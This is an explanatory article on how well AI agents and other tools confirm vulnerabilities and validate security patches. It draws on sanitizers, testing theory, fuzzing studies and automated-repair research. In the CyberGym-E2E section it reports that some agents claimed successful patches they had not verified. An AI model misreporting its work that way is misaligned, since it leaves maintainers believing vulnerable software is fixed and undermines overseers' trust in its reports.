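# Are AI agents worse at verifying software fixes than at finding flaws?

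## From a suspected flaw to a verified fix

A software vulnerability is a defect that lets someone make a program do something its owner never meant to allow, such as reveal another user's data or run an attacker's code. For decades, people have looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and running automated tools, and have mostly fixed them by hand. People now also use language models for both tasks, usually as agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it calls tools such as a shell, a code editor or a test runner and uses the results to choose its next step.

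One claim about these agents is that they are good at spotting suspected vulnerabilities but much weaker at verification, which means confirming that a flaw is real and checking that a repair removes it. Verification covers several tasks, and the claim means something different for each. A small invented bug helps to distinguish them.

### The life of a small bug

Suppose a program displays photographs, and each photo file ends with a caption, preceded by a number that gives the caption's length in bytes. One function, the reader, reads that number. The display function copies that many bytes to the screen, and the export function copies that many into a new file. The program never checks the number against the caption's actual length. If the caption has 20 bytes and the number is 5,000, the display function copies the 20 bytes and then 4,980 more from whatever comes next in memory.

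MITRE's *CWE-130*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers this kind of mistake. Its examples include Heartbleed, a bug in which a mismatched length let outsiders read memory that could include private cryptographic keys. The entry's remedy is a simple check that the stated length matches the data.

Now suppose someone asks an agent to audit the photo program. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) contrasts such an agent with an older kind of detector, a classifier that labels a fixed fragment of code as safe or unsafe. The agent searches the whole repository, forms hypotheses, tests them with tools it chooses, and revises them based on the results. It depends on a scaffold, such as Codex, Claude Code or OpenHands, which is the software around the model that gives it tools and controls when it stops.

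The agent notices that nothing checks the caption length. This is a candidate finding, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has yet shown to be real. The suspicion may be wrong, because some other part of the program might reject such files before the reader opens them.

To test its suspicion, the agent makes a photo file with a mismatched length and runs the program on it. If the fault appears reliably, the file is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or program that triggers a vulnerability reproducibly. A fuzzer runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs to make it fail, so a finding from fuzzing already comes with a PoC. An agent that reads code starts with only a suspicion and may never produce a PoC.

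An exploit is a working attack that gains something from the vulnerability, which a PoC need not do. If a website runs the photo program on uploaded pictures, an attacker who gets other visitors' data back inside a caption has an exploit. The bug is still real if the neighbouring memory never holds anything of value, but this attack then gains nothing.

The next step is triage, which means deciding which reports are real, new and serious. In Anthropic's effort to find flaws in widely used software, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers reproduce the issue, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report to the maintainers. Someone then writes a patch, a change to the code meant to remove the vulnerability, and someone validates it before the maintainers release a new version.

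Anthropic describes a convention in which finders publish a vulnerability 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, automatically checks a developer's fix and makes the issue public once the fix passes or 90 days after the report, whichever is earlier, according to Google's *Architecture* page. A patch that only seems to work is therefore dangerous, because attackers learn where to look once the vulnerability is published, while users believe they are safe.

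### How a sanitizer and a test give a verdict

An oracle is anything used to judge whether a program's behaviour is right, such as a test, a crash detector or a specification. The photo program needs one because it may not crash. It may keep running and display the stray bytes as gibberish.

For memory bugs, the usual oracle is a sanitizer, a tool built into a program that reports memory errors and similar faults as they happen. *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (2018) explains how a common one, AddressSanitizer, works. The compiler adds instructions that surround each object in memory with forbidden strips, called redzones, and keep a table that marks memory as valid or invalid, using one byte for every eight bytes of memory. Before each read or write, the added code checks the table. In the photo program, the display function copies 20 bytes without trouble, then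 reaches a redzone at the next byte, and the run ends. According to the tool's manual, LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the program prints an error report and exits with a code that signals failure. A script can read this code without human help.

An alarm from this tool is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. The LLVM project does not expect false positives, so an alarm is almost certainly a real memory error. But *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) says the tool catches "many (but not all)" unsafe accesses, and it can miss a read that skips past a redzone entirely. It also checks only the inputs that somebody runs, and it cannot detect whole classes of flaw. If the photo program showed private albums to visitors who had not logged in, every memory access would be valid and the sanitizer would raise no alarm.

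A regression test checks that existing behaviour still works after a change. A developer records an input, such as a photo to open, and the output it should produce, such as the caption "Lake at dusk". After each change, the test runner compares the program's output with the recorded one and reports any mismatch. This check is exact for that photo, but regression tests cover only the cases a developer thought to record.

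Three possible patches for the caption bug show how these verdicts combine. The first adds a length check inside the display function. The second removes captions from the program. The third makes the file reader compare the length with the data and reject the file if they disagree. The checks in the table follow the four that Le, Shi and Xing (2026) apply to agents' patches in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. The "developer's test" is a test that the maintainers added with their own fix.

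| Check | Length check in the display function | Captions removed | Length check in the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program builds | pass | pass | pass |
| The PoC no longer sets off the sanitizer | pass | pass | pass |
| Old regression tests ("Lake at dusk") | pass | fail | pass |
| Developer's test: export the faulty photo, expect a refusal | fail | fail | pass |

Without the last row, the check in the display function looks as good as the check in the reader. The display check is then a plausible patch, meaning that it passes the available tests whether or not it is correct. *PatchIsland* (2026) justifies the separate term by noting that a patch can suppress the symptom without fixing the root cause, the defect that makes the failure possible. Here the root cause is in the reader, so with only the display check in place, the export function still copies 4,980 bytes too many.

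*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug of this kind in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. The sanitizer reported a bad read in the part of mruby that runs programs, but the mistake was in the compiler, which had packed a function's arguments incorrectly. A check at the crash site stopped the reported crash, but other routines could still make the same bad read, and some inputs made the program silently compute with the wrong arguments.

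A patch can also be too strict. Le and colleagues discuss a crash in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints. One patch raises an error unless both endpoints are strings. It stops the crash and passes all the older tests, but it rejects a number paired with a numeral written as text, which PHP is supposed to accept. The patch fails only the developers' new test, which their own fix passes.

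### Three jobs called verification

*Confirming a finding* means showing that a candidate is a real vulnerability, usually with a PoC. A good PoC confirms the flaw, but a failed attempt shows very little, since the flaw may be absent or the attempt may have been clumsy. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026), which describes an agent that tries to trigger suspected flaws in Python code, therefore defines its "not triggered" verdict as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the code is safe. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) also argues that agents report too many candidates for people to verify by hand, and recommends running the software to filter out the false ones.

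*Showing that a flaw can be exploited* goes further than triggering it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents start with an input that triggers a known flaw and must turn that input into a working exploit. Defenders can also use this skill to rank vulnerabilities by severity, decide what to patch first and test whether their protections hold. But a maintainer can repair the caption bug without seeing an exploit for it, so weakness at this task would slow attackers more than it would slow repairs.

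*Validating a patch* means checking that it removes the vulnerability and keeps the program's intended behaviour. The minimum test in *The History Is the Detector* (2026) requires the PoC to work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again once the patch is removed. The last run rules out other reasons for the failure, such as a broken set-up, but the test covers only one input. Shen and colleagues go further by running many crashing inputs, generated by fuzzing, to check whether the flaw is gone, and harmless inputs to check whether the program gives the same results as a copy with a carefully checked reference fix.

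The other method is expert review, in which a reviewer works out the root cause and judges whether the patch addresses it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) calls this method usually reliable but too laborious for today's backlogs. It also warns that a patch can pass every automated replay while the defect remains reachable by another path. Working systems combine the two methods. When Google attached CodeMender, an agent that writes patches, to OSS-Fuzz, it required each patch to compile, stop the crash and pass the functionality tests. Kilian and Ingram add in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that a Google engineer also reads each patch during the trial phase. Checking a fix may be harder in principle than showing a flaw, since a single input can prove that a flaw exists but not that it has been fixed.

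### Producing an artefact and judging one

For each of these jobs, an agent can either make something or judge what someone else has made. It can build a PoC or decide whether to believe a bug report, and it can write a patch or review one. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for autonomous security systems run by the US defense research agency DARPA, scored making and judging separately. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, lists points for a working PoC (which the contest calls a proof of vulnerability, or PoV), points for a patch, and fewer points for judging whether an alert from a code-analysis tool was valid.

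Most benchmarks measure only whether an agent can produce a fix. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) follows a vulnerability through its whole life cycle, and its procedure is typical. Software outside the agent's control runs the agent's PoC on the unpatched program and looks for a sanitizer crash, runs it again on the patched program, and then runs the project's tests, which the agent cannot edit. The score records whether the patch passed, but not whether the agent could have told a good patch from a bad one. Shi and colleagues have a practical reason to keep the check outside the agent's control, since in some of the failed runs they inspected, agents claimed to have produced a successful patch without having verified it.

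The two abilities overlap, because an agent that writes a patch also judges its own drafts when it rebuilds the program, reruns the PoC and decides whether to stop. But much of that judgment comes from the sanitizer and the tests. Patching scores mostly don't measure the ability a reviewer needs when no test covers the problem, such as noticing that export is still broken despite the length check in the display function. If one model both detects and verifies, the same mistaken reasoning can also enter both steps, a risk of self-review that *Beyond Static Guarantees* acknowledges in its own design.

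### The claim and its narrower forms

The strong claim is that agents are much worse at all three jobs (confirming findings, showing that the flaws can be exploited, and validating patches) than at spotting possible flaws. People often use the same words to make several weaker claims.

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hypothesis-verification asymmetry": an agent needs little effort to suspect a flaw but far more to confirm it, because it has to trace data through the program, run the program and build a proof of concept. With a fixed budget, it cannot check everything it suspects. This could be true even of an agent that is very good at verification, and it is presumably true of human testers too.

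Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that progress on software security is now "limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch" what AI finds. The company says the bottleneck is the human capacity to triage reports and to design and deploy patches. Any sufficiently fast finder would create such a backlog, so the backlog alone is weak evidence about how well agents verify.

Two other versions of the claim do concern ability. Agents might confirm findings well and fail only on patches, by blocking the PoC without fixing the root cause. Or they might produce good PoCs and patches when a sanitizer or test suite gives them feedback, but judge poorly without it. The reverse of the strong claim is also possible, because an agent that receives a crash report knows where the program failed, while an agent that has to find the flaw starts with the whole repository.

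### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same flaws and the same models for both tasks. Otherwise, a gap between finding and fixing may only reflect subtler bugs in one test or an older model in the other. CyberGym-E2E meets this condition with two tasks on the same set of vulnerabilities. In one, the agent gets the PoC and the crash log and only has to write the patch, while in the other it has to do everything itself. But the tasks also differ in how much help the agent gets, and Le and colleagues argue that a success rate can only be interpreted relative to the information the scaffold supplies, even details such as how to build the project.

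The checks for finding and fixing flaws also have to be equally strict. Suppose an agent gets credit for finding the caption bug if it names the right function, but its patch has to handle a thousand malicious photos and pass a maintainer's review. The agent will look better at finding flaws than at fixing them, whatever its abilities. It will look better at fixing them if a benchmark requires a working PoC for each finding but accepts any patch that stops a single crash.

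Any measure of an agent's accuracy has to count false alarms as well as hits. If a program has 1,000 functions, five of them vulnerable, and an agent flags 200, including all five, its hit rate is 100 per cent, but only 2.5 per cent of its reports are right. Likewise, a reviewer that rejects every patch catches all the bad ones but also rejects all the good ones. Zhang, Park and colleagues explain that the AI Cyber Challenge penalised inaccurate submissions. A system that was right in 40 per cent of its submissions on a challenge lost 13 per cent of its points for that challenge, while one that was right in 90 per cent lost almost nothing.

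## What theory says about checking a fix

There is a logical reason to expect fixes to be harder to check than flaws, and it applies to human reviewers as much as to agents. The argument is good, but people tend to conclude more from it than it supports.

### One input against every input

Write P for the original program, P′ for the patched one, and Bad(P, x) for "running P on input x causes the fault". The claim that the program has the flaw is then:

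∃x: Bad(P, x)

In words, at least one input causes the fault. A single PoC settles the matter.

A correct patch needs two claims, and both are about every input. Shen and colleagues define a valid patch this way, and a slightly simplified version of their definition reads:

∀x: if Bad(P, x), then not Bad(P′, x)

∀x: if x is a legitimate input, then P′(x) = Intended(x)

The first line means that no input that used to cause the fault still does. The second means that every legitimate input still gives the correct result. The length check in the photo program's display function doesn't meet the first requirement, because some files still cause the fault on export, and removing captions doesn't meet the second.

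One bad run refutes either claim, but no number of good runs proves it. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The program converted a name to a number and used it as a position in a table without checking that the table was that long. One wrong patch stopped the resulting crash by making the program refuse every name it could read, including the malicious one. The patch passed the developers' tests because none of them checked this behaviour. Any valid name exposes the mistake, because the old program creates a file for it and the patched program refuses.

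Rejecting a bad patch therefore has the same logical form as finding a flaw, because both require finding one input that exposes a problem. Only approving a patch requires a claim about every input. An agent that is good at finding flaws might well be good at rejecting bad patches too.

The asymmetry also holds for someone who reads code without running it. The computer scientist Peter O'Hearn devised a formal logic for proving that a program has a bug. In *Program analysis*, Bruni and Gori (2024) reproduce a slide on which O'Hearn says that someone proving a bug can "forget some of the paths" that execution can take through the code, while someone proving correctness has to keep track of all of them. An auditor can find the caption bug by following the length from the reader to the display function, without knowing that the export function exists, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the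 export function will approve the wrong patch.

### What a clean test run is worth

The best-known statement of the asymmetry is in Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible inputs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that people can use testing to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence".

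The claim that testing cannot show the absence of bugs is a little too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can try every input if a function has few of them. A tester can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that the program treats all members of a class alike, and try one from each. But this second method relies on knowing how the program works inside, as Dijkstra advised. He was criticizing testing that treats the program as a sealed box.

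Sealed-box testing gives a statistical guarantee. Suppose a patched program passes 10,000 independent random tests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of passing them all would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 10,000. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. If none of n patients has a given side effect, they take its rate to be at most 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such research, warns that seeing no events does not show that a treatment is harmless.

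The guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the patch leaves a fault that a single 32-bit value triggers. There are about 4.3 billion such values, so 10,000 random tests would have about a 2 in a million chance of including the right one. The program would almost certainly pass, and the statistical bound would be true, since random inputs would trigger the fault far less often than 3 times in 10,000. An attacker who finds the value in the code can trigger the fault every time.

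A tester can also choose inputs by reading the code, and Sarker and Lahiri measured how much this helps. They introduced small errors into developers' fixes, such as a reversed condition or an off-by-one limit, to create 251 wrong patches that still stopped the original crash. They then compared the old and patched programs on harmless inputs. Inputs made by altering the PoC mechanically exposed 10 per cent of the wrong patches. When a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, first read the patch and worked out where the two programs ought to differ, the resulting inputs exposed 64 per cent. These artificial errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes agents make, but the size of the gain fits Dijkstra's advice well.

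### What Rice's theorem rules out

The mathematician Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can correctly report whether a program is safe in every case.

The photo program can illustrate the proof. A perfect checker would be able to tell whether any program ever reads past the end of a caption. For any computation that does not itself read captions, we could write a program that runs the computation and then reads past the end of a caption. This program commits the fault only if the computation finishes, so the checker would reveal whether it finishes. That is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

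The theorem rules out only a single method that gives the right yes or no for all programs. It doesn't stop anyone from proving that one particular patch is correct, and it allows tools that sometimes return no answer. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) gives a version of the theorem for verifiers that may answer "true" or "don't know". A verifier that never approves a bad program must fail to approve some good ones, and many useful tools have this limitation. Programming languages with strict type systems similarly reject any program that they cannot check, including some harmless ones.

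Here too, finding a fault differs from ruling one out. A search that tries every input, for longer and longer running times, will eventually find a fault if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and nobody watching can tell whether it is about to find one. Strictly, the theorem describes an idealised machine, since real computers have finite memory, but Dijkstra's figure of 10,000 years for one multiplier shows that exhaustive checking can still be impractical. The limit applies to every automatic checker, so it can't explain a weakness peculiar to language models.

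### The oracle problem

Even someone who could run every input would still need to know which results were right. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) call this the test oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, and argue that researchers have made much less progress on it than on generating test inputs.

Their survey sorts oracles by where the knowledge of correct behaviour comes from. An implicit oracle uses facts that hold for nearly all programs, such as that a crash is a fault. A sanitizer is an implicit oracle, and can be used without knowing what the program is for. A derived oracle uses an existing source, often an earlier version of the program. A specified oracle uses a formal description of the intended behaviour, which developers seldom write. When none of these is available, a person has to look at the result and decide whether it is correct.

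The claim that a patch removes the flaw is easier to check than the claim that it preserves the program's intended behavior. For a memory bug, a sanitizer can check the first claim on any input someone runs, so the only difficulty is running enough inputs. The second claim also requires knowing what the program should do, and no general fact about programs settles whether a photo should have a caption. *The History Is the Detector* requires undoing the patch to see whether the PoC works again, but a patch that removes captions passes that test too.

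The old program is the obvious substitute for a specification, since it presumably behaved correctly in most cases. Sarker and Lahiri expect the patched program to behave the same as the vulnerable one on any input that the vulnerable one handles without crashing. But developers sometimes change such behaviour on purpose. In another OpenSC bug, the old code carried on after certain errors without crashing, and the developers' fix made it stop and report them. The comparison therefore flagged a correct fix as suspect. Overall, the method flagged 64 per cent of the incorrect patches and 18 per cent of the correct ones.

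The oracle problem can also arise when confirming a finding. If the photo program shows an album to a visitor who has not logged in, a PoC can reproduce this reliably, but somebody still has to know that the album was private. For flaws of this kind, a PoC is less self-evident, so confirming it differs much less from checking a patch.

### When most candidates are false

Triage is also difficult because, when few candidate findings are real, even an accurate reviewer can accept more false findings than real ones. Suppose an agent reports 1,000 candidate findings, of which 20 are real, and a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. The reviewer judges nine in ten candidates correctly but accepts 18 real findings and 98 false ones, so about 84 per cent of the accepted findings are wrong.

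Now give the same reviewer 1,000 patches, of which 700 are good. With the same error rates, the reviewer accepts 630 good patches and 30 bad ones, and more than 95 per cent of the accepted patches are right. Anyone who compared only these final percentages would conclude that the reviewer was hopeless at confirming findings and excellent at validating patches. The skill is identical, and only the mix of cases has changed. (The 30 bad patches may still do more harm than the 98 false findings, which mostly waste people's time.)

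For memory bugs, requiring a PoC and running it with a sanitizer could cut the 98 false findings to nearly none, because a sanitizer almost never raises a false alarm. But reviewers would miss any real flaw for which nobody managed to build a PoC.

### Where the logical argument falls short

The argument from logic compares checking a fix with checking a PoC, whereas the claim about agents compares it with finding a flaw. Finding a flaw can be far harder than confirming one that somebody else has found. Suppose a single 32-bit value triggers the original flaw. Someone testing at random would need about 13 billion tests for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it. The person who checks the fix already has the value, and usually the crash report too.

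One formal result points the other way. Cousot and colleagues distinguish *analysis*, discovering a true statement about a program, from *verification*, checking a statement that somebody supplies. They prove that a tool for analysis can always be turned into an equally powerful tool for verification, but that the reverse is impossible in general when there are infinitely many possible statements. Their theorem concerns true statements about behaviour, not bugs, so it doesn't show that finding flaws is harder than checking patches. It does suggest that a patch is easier to review if its author also states why it works, for instance that every length leaving the reader matches its caption, because the reviewer can then check that reason without having to discover it.

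A claim about every input can also have a short justification. To approve the length check in the reader, a reviewer needs to establish that the reader rejects every mismatch and that no other code gets the length from elsewhere. These two facts cover every possible photo, so the reviewer doesn't need to open any. The difficulty depends on the number of routes through the code, which may be small even when the number of inputs is enormous. The risk is that the reviewer overlooks a route, as in the mruby bug, where other routines could still make the same bad read.

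### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification turns this reasoning into a mathematical proof that a computer can check and that covers every input. It also offers a way to use agents without trusting them. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a proposal by the computer scientist Erik Meijer in which an agent must prove that its planned actions are safe before carrying them out. Like a banknote, such a proof is hard to make and easy to check. If agents could supply proofs with their patches, a small, reliable program could check the proofs, as such programs already do for machine-checked mathematics.

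But a proof only shows that a program matches its specification, and the specification can be wrong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives an example. Its author wrote a short function that returns the item before x in a list (or the last item, if x comes first), and a specification for it in Dafny, a verification tool. For the list a, r, x, r, the specification would have rejected the correct answer, and the author noticed the mistake only while checking the essay for errors. Dafny also raised a false alarm about an empty list, a case that could not arise. Writing a correct specification for a whole photo program would be much harder than writing one for this small function.

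A patch must remove the flaw and keep the program doing what it is supposed to do, and the first requirement is again easier to specify. "Never read outside the caption" is easy to write down, and much the same rule works for any program. But the patch that removes captions satisfies that rule, and so does the OpenSC patch that refuses every valid name. Rejecting them requires a specification of what the program is supposed to do, which Barr and colleagues observe that people seldom write.

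### Predictions for the three jobs

For *confirming a finding*, these arguments predict few false confirmations when agents must trigger a memory bug with a sanitizer running, and many when agents judge by reading alone, especially if real flaws are rare among the candidates. Dismissing a candidate is harder to justify than confirming one, because it means claiming that no input triggers the flaw.

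Similarly, a working exploit proves that a flaw can be exploited, but a failed attempt does not show that the flaw is harmless. Theory gives no estimate of how long the search for an exploit will take, so it cannot predict whether agents will be good at finding one.

Agents validating a patch are likely to err mostly by approving patches that look plausible but are wrong. They are also more likely to miss damage to intended behaviour than a remaining crash, because a sanitizer cannot detect such damage.

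These arguments don't establish how often agents' patches are wrong. That depends on how many real bugs have a second route like the export function, and on how often agents think to look for it. If most fixes are as simple as a length check in the reader, the claim about every input will be easy for agents to check, and finding the flaw may remain the harder job.

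## What fuzzing and program-repair research found before AI agents

Theory does not predict how often fixes fail in practice, but researchers were measuring this well before language models could write patches. They worked with fuzzers, which produced more crashes than anyone could read, and automated repair tools, which generated patches by trial and error. In both fields, checks later showed that some of the published counts were far too high.

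### Counting bugs by their crashes

Suppose a fuzzer runs overnight on the photo program and saves thousands of photos that crash it. Some make the program read one byte too many and others 5,000, and the crash can happen during display or export, but one missing length check causes them all. Reducing these crashes to a list of distinct bugs is called deduplication.

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* describes three methods for identifying crashes caused by the same bug. The first, one of the oldest, uses the stack trace, the chain of function calls under way when the program crashed. A tool condenses the trace into a short code, called a stack hash, and treats crashes with the same hash as the same bug. The second compares which parts of the code ran for each input, and the third traces the bad data backwards from the crash.

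Stack hashes can overcount or undercount bugs. The caption bug leaves one trace when it crashes the display function and another when it crashes the export function, so it counts as two bugs. Two unrelated functions might each corrupt a piece of text and pass it to the same printing routine, which then crashes. If the hash covers only the last few calls, these two bugs count as one.

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, measured the size of these errors. They ran two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, on an old version of a small developers' tool called cxxfilt and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's coverage method classed as unique. Developers had since fixed most of the bugs, so Klees and colleagues built 812 later versions, ran every input on each one, and noted which change stopped each crash. If one fix stopped two crashes, they counted them as one bug.

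Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs, so the coverage method had overcounted the bugs by a factor of more than 6,000. Stack hashing overcounted less, producing 595 hashes for the nine bugs, but about 16 per cent of the hashes belonged to more than one bug. Only two inputs triggered the rarest bug, and both had hashes that other bugs also produced, so a tool that kept one crash per hash could have discarded both inputs and missed the bug.

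Such miscounting can also change which fuzzer seems better. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes per run than AFL, a highly statistically significant difference, but it found only slightly more bugs, and that difference fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.066). Yet only about a quarter of the 32 fuzzing papers that Klees and colleagues reviewed had counted bugs directly.

Their own method defines a bug by its fix, which is a weakness because an unrelated change can rearrange memory so that an old error no longer crashes the program. To guard against this, they added sanitizers to every version and counted a sanitizer report as a crash. Even so, four inputs stopped crashing the program after changes that seemed to them unrelated to the bug. Validating a patch by rerunning a PoC carries the same risk.

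Tracing a crash to the change that introduced the bug is also unreliable. Linux developers use an automatic method called cause bisection, which tests older versions of the kernel to find where the bug first appeared. *How Well Industry-Level Cause Bisection Works in Real-World* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that only a third of its results were correct. Most failures came from bugs that did not reproduce reliably and from mistakes in triage. The correct results pointed to the right developer and the right part of the code, and shortened the time to a fix.

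### Reaching, triggering and detecting a bug

Researchers can avoid deduplication by testing fuzzers on programs whose bugs they already know. For *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) took 118 bugs from old reports and put them back into recent versions of seven widely used programs, including OpenSSL and the image library libpng. They added a small probe next to each bug to record two events. The program *reaches* a bug when it runs the faulty code, and *triggers* it when the data at that moment also satisfy the condition for a fault. A tool *detects* the bug if it then identifies the fault. In the photo program, any photo with a caption reaches the bug, a mismatched length triggers it, and the sanitizer detects it.

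Hazimeh and colleagues ran seven fuzzers ten times on each program, for 24 hours each time. Together the fuzzers reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43. They all reached one OpenSSL bug within 10 seconds, but took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it. Triggering one libpng bug required an image with one exact width out of billions of possible values, and only three fuzzers did it.

The gap remains with recent versions of the tools. In an update, *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on a revised set of 127 bugs. Together, the fuzzers reached 77 bugs and triggered 43. The best fuzzer triggered 40 and the worst 10.

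This gap only loosely resembles the one between suspecting a flaw and confirming it, because a fuzzer that runs a faulty line doesn't suspect anything. Hazimeh and colleagues, who built the benchmark, are a closer parallel to an agent with a candidate finding, because they knew where each bug was and had the bug report and the developers' fix. They collected PoCs from public reports and ran several fuzzing campaigns to find the rest, yet they had a working PoC for only 45 per cent of the 118 bugs. They call writing PoCs by hand arduous, since it requires knowledge of both the program and its input format. Some of the missing PoCs may be impossible to produce, because later changes to the surrounding code can make an old bug harmless. But the 2020 tests also showed that longer fuzzing runs triggered more of these bugs, so some of the missing PoCs only required more fuzzing time.

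A bug can go undetected even when it is easy to trigger. In one libpng bug, a program's two ways of looking up the size of an image's colour table can give different answers. Nothing crashes, so a sanitizer doesn't report it.

### What one proof of concept leaves out

A maintainer who judges a bug by what its PoC does can underestimate the bug, as Jiang, Gan and colleagues showed in *Evocatio* (2022). One example was a flaw in sudo, a program that lets Unix users run commands with an administrator's powers. The initial PoC seemed to write a single byte outside its proper place in memory. AddressSanitizer normally stops a program at the first bad access, so it can report one byte when the program was about to write many more. Evocatio lets the program continue and then varies the parts of the input that affect the fault. Within ten minutes it turned that PoC into more than 200, the worst of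 which wrote 120 bytes.

Jiang and colleagues tested the tool on 38 memory bugs in eight open-source programs. About half could cause a type of error that the original PoC had not shown. Ten bugs that had seemed only to read memory could also write to it, which is usually more dangerous. A maintainer who prioritized the bugs by their original PoCs would have ranked some of them too low.

The new PoCs also exposed incomplete patches. For 16 of the bugs, Jiang and colleagues could identify a single change meant to fix only that bug. All 16 patches stopped the original PoC, but seven failed on PoCs that Evocatio had generated. An existing crash-exploration tool in the fuzzer AFL++ exposed only one of the seven, a patch in libming, a library for Flash files. The libming developers believed they had fixed the bug in March 2018, but the newest version still crashed almost four years later.

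Sixteen patches are too few to give a general failure rate, and all of them concerned memory errors. However, a benchmark that reran only the original PoC would have passed all 16. For this reason, Shen and colleagues now test agents' patches on many fuzzed inputs.

### Patches that satisfied the tests and nothing else

Researchers working on automated repair had the same problem with test suites. GenProg, RSRepair and AE, three well-known repair tools from before language models, use the generate-and-validate method. Each tool takes a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It makes many small changes, mostly by deleting code or copying lines from elsewhere in the program, and keeps any version that passes every test. Researchers reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

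In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches. The table counts the bugs for which each tool had at least one patch of the given kind.

| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported fixed | Plausible patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
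| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (deletes code only) | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The count fell from "reported" to "plausible" because the test scripts had errors. Some scripts checked only that the program ended without signalling an error and ignored its output. The count fell again from "plausible" to "correct" because the tests covered too little. For every incorrect patch, Qi and colleagues had a test case that exposed the mistake.

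Most of the plausible patches removed part of the program, like the patch that deletes captions from the photo program. GenProg had produced 110 plausible patches, often several for the same bug, and 104 of them amounted to a single deletion. Some patches deleted important checks and introduced new buffer overflows, a common kind of vulnerability. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for at least as many bugs as each of the other three tools. Developers could also often use Kali's patches to see which lines to change.

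GenProg was also bad at writing fixes, and the poor checks hid this. When Qi and colleagues reran it with corrected scripts and extra tests on the bugs it had patched wrongly, it produced no patches. Often it could not have succeeded, because no combination of its permitted changes was a correct fix. The changes available to a later tool included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have made only three of those patches.

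Human readers had missed the problem too. Several papers had analysed these patches, but Qi and colleagues found none that had systematically checked whether they were correct. In one study, developers answered questions about how easy GenProg's patches would be to maintain. The results favoured the patches, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that any of the developers had thought them incorrect.

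Researchers call a patch *overfitted*, a term borrowed from machine learning, when it passes the tests used to build it but fails others. In the same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, measured overfitting in a controlled experiment using 998 faulty programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each of the six assignments had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment's description, and a program generated most of the other from a model solution. In the main experiment, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) could use only the instructor's tests to build patches, and Smith and colleagues used the other set to evaluate them.

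Each tool found patches for nearly 60 per cent of the programs it tried, counting only patches that passed every test the tool was given. The median patch passed only 75 per cent of the tests the tool had not seen. If a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were more likely to break something than to improve the program. This is worrying for mature software, which usually passes nearly all its tests. Patches were better when the tools had more tests, and tests written by the instructor led to better patches than generated tests did.

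The students also overfitted, and neither tool did significantly better than them. During the course they could see how many tests their program passed, but not what the tests were. They were beginners, though, and the model solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the comparison is weak evidence about professionals. Le, Thung and colleagues also found overfitting in repair tools that derive a patch from logical constraints on what the program should do, rather than by trial and error.

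Automatically generated tests catch some mistakes in patches better than others. Tests that record what the old program does will catch much of the new damage a patch causes. They are of little use for finding any part of the bug that the patch left unfixed, because the old program's behaviour is wrong in those cases.

### How often people get fixes wrong

Professional developers make these mistakes too. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs in released versions of Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 15 to 24 per cent of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of operations that run at once, 39 per cent were wrong. This is consistent with clean test runs being misleading, because a faulty fix may pass a test only because the timing was lucky.

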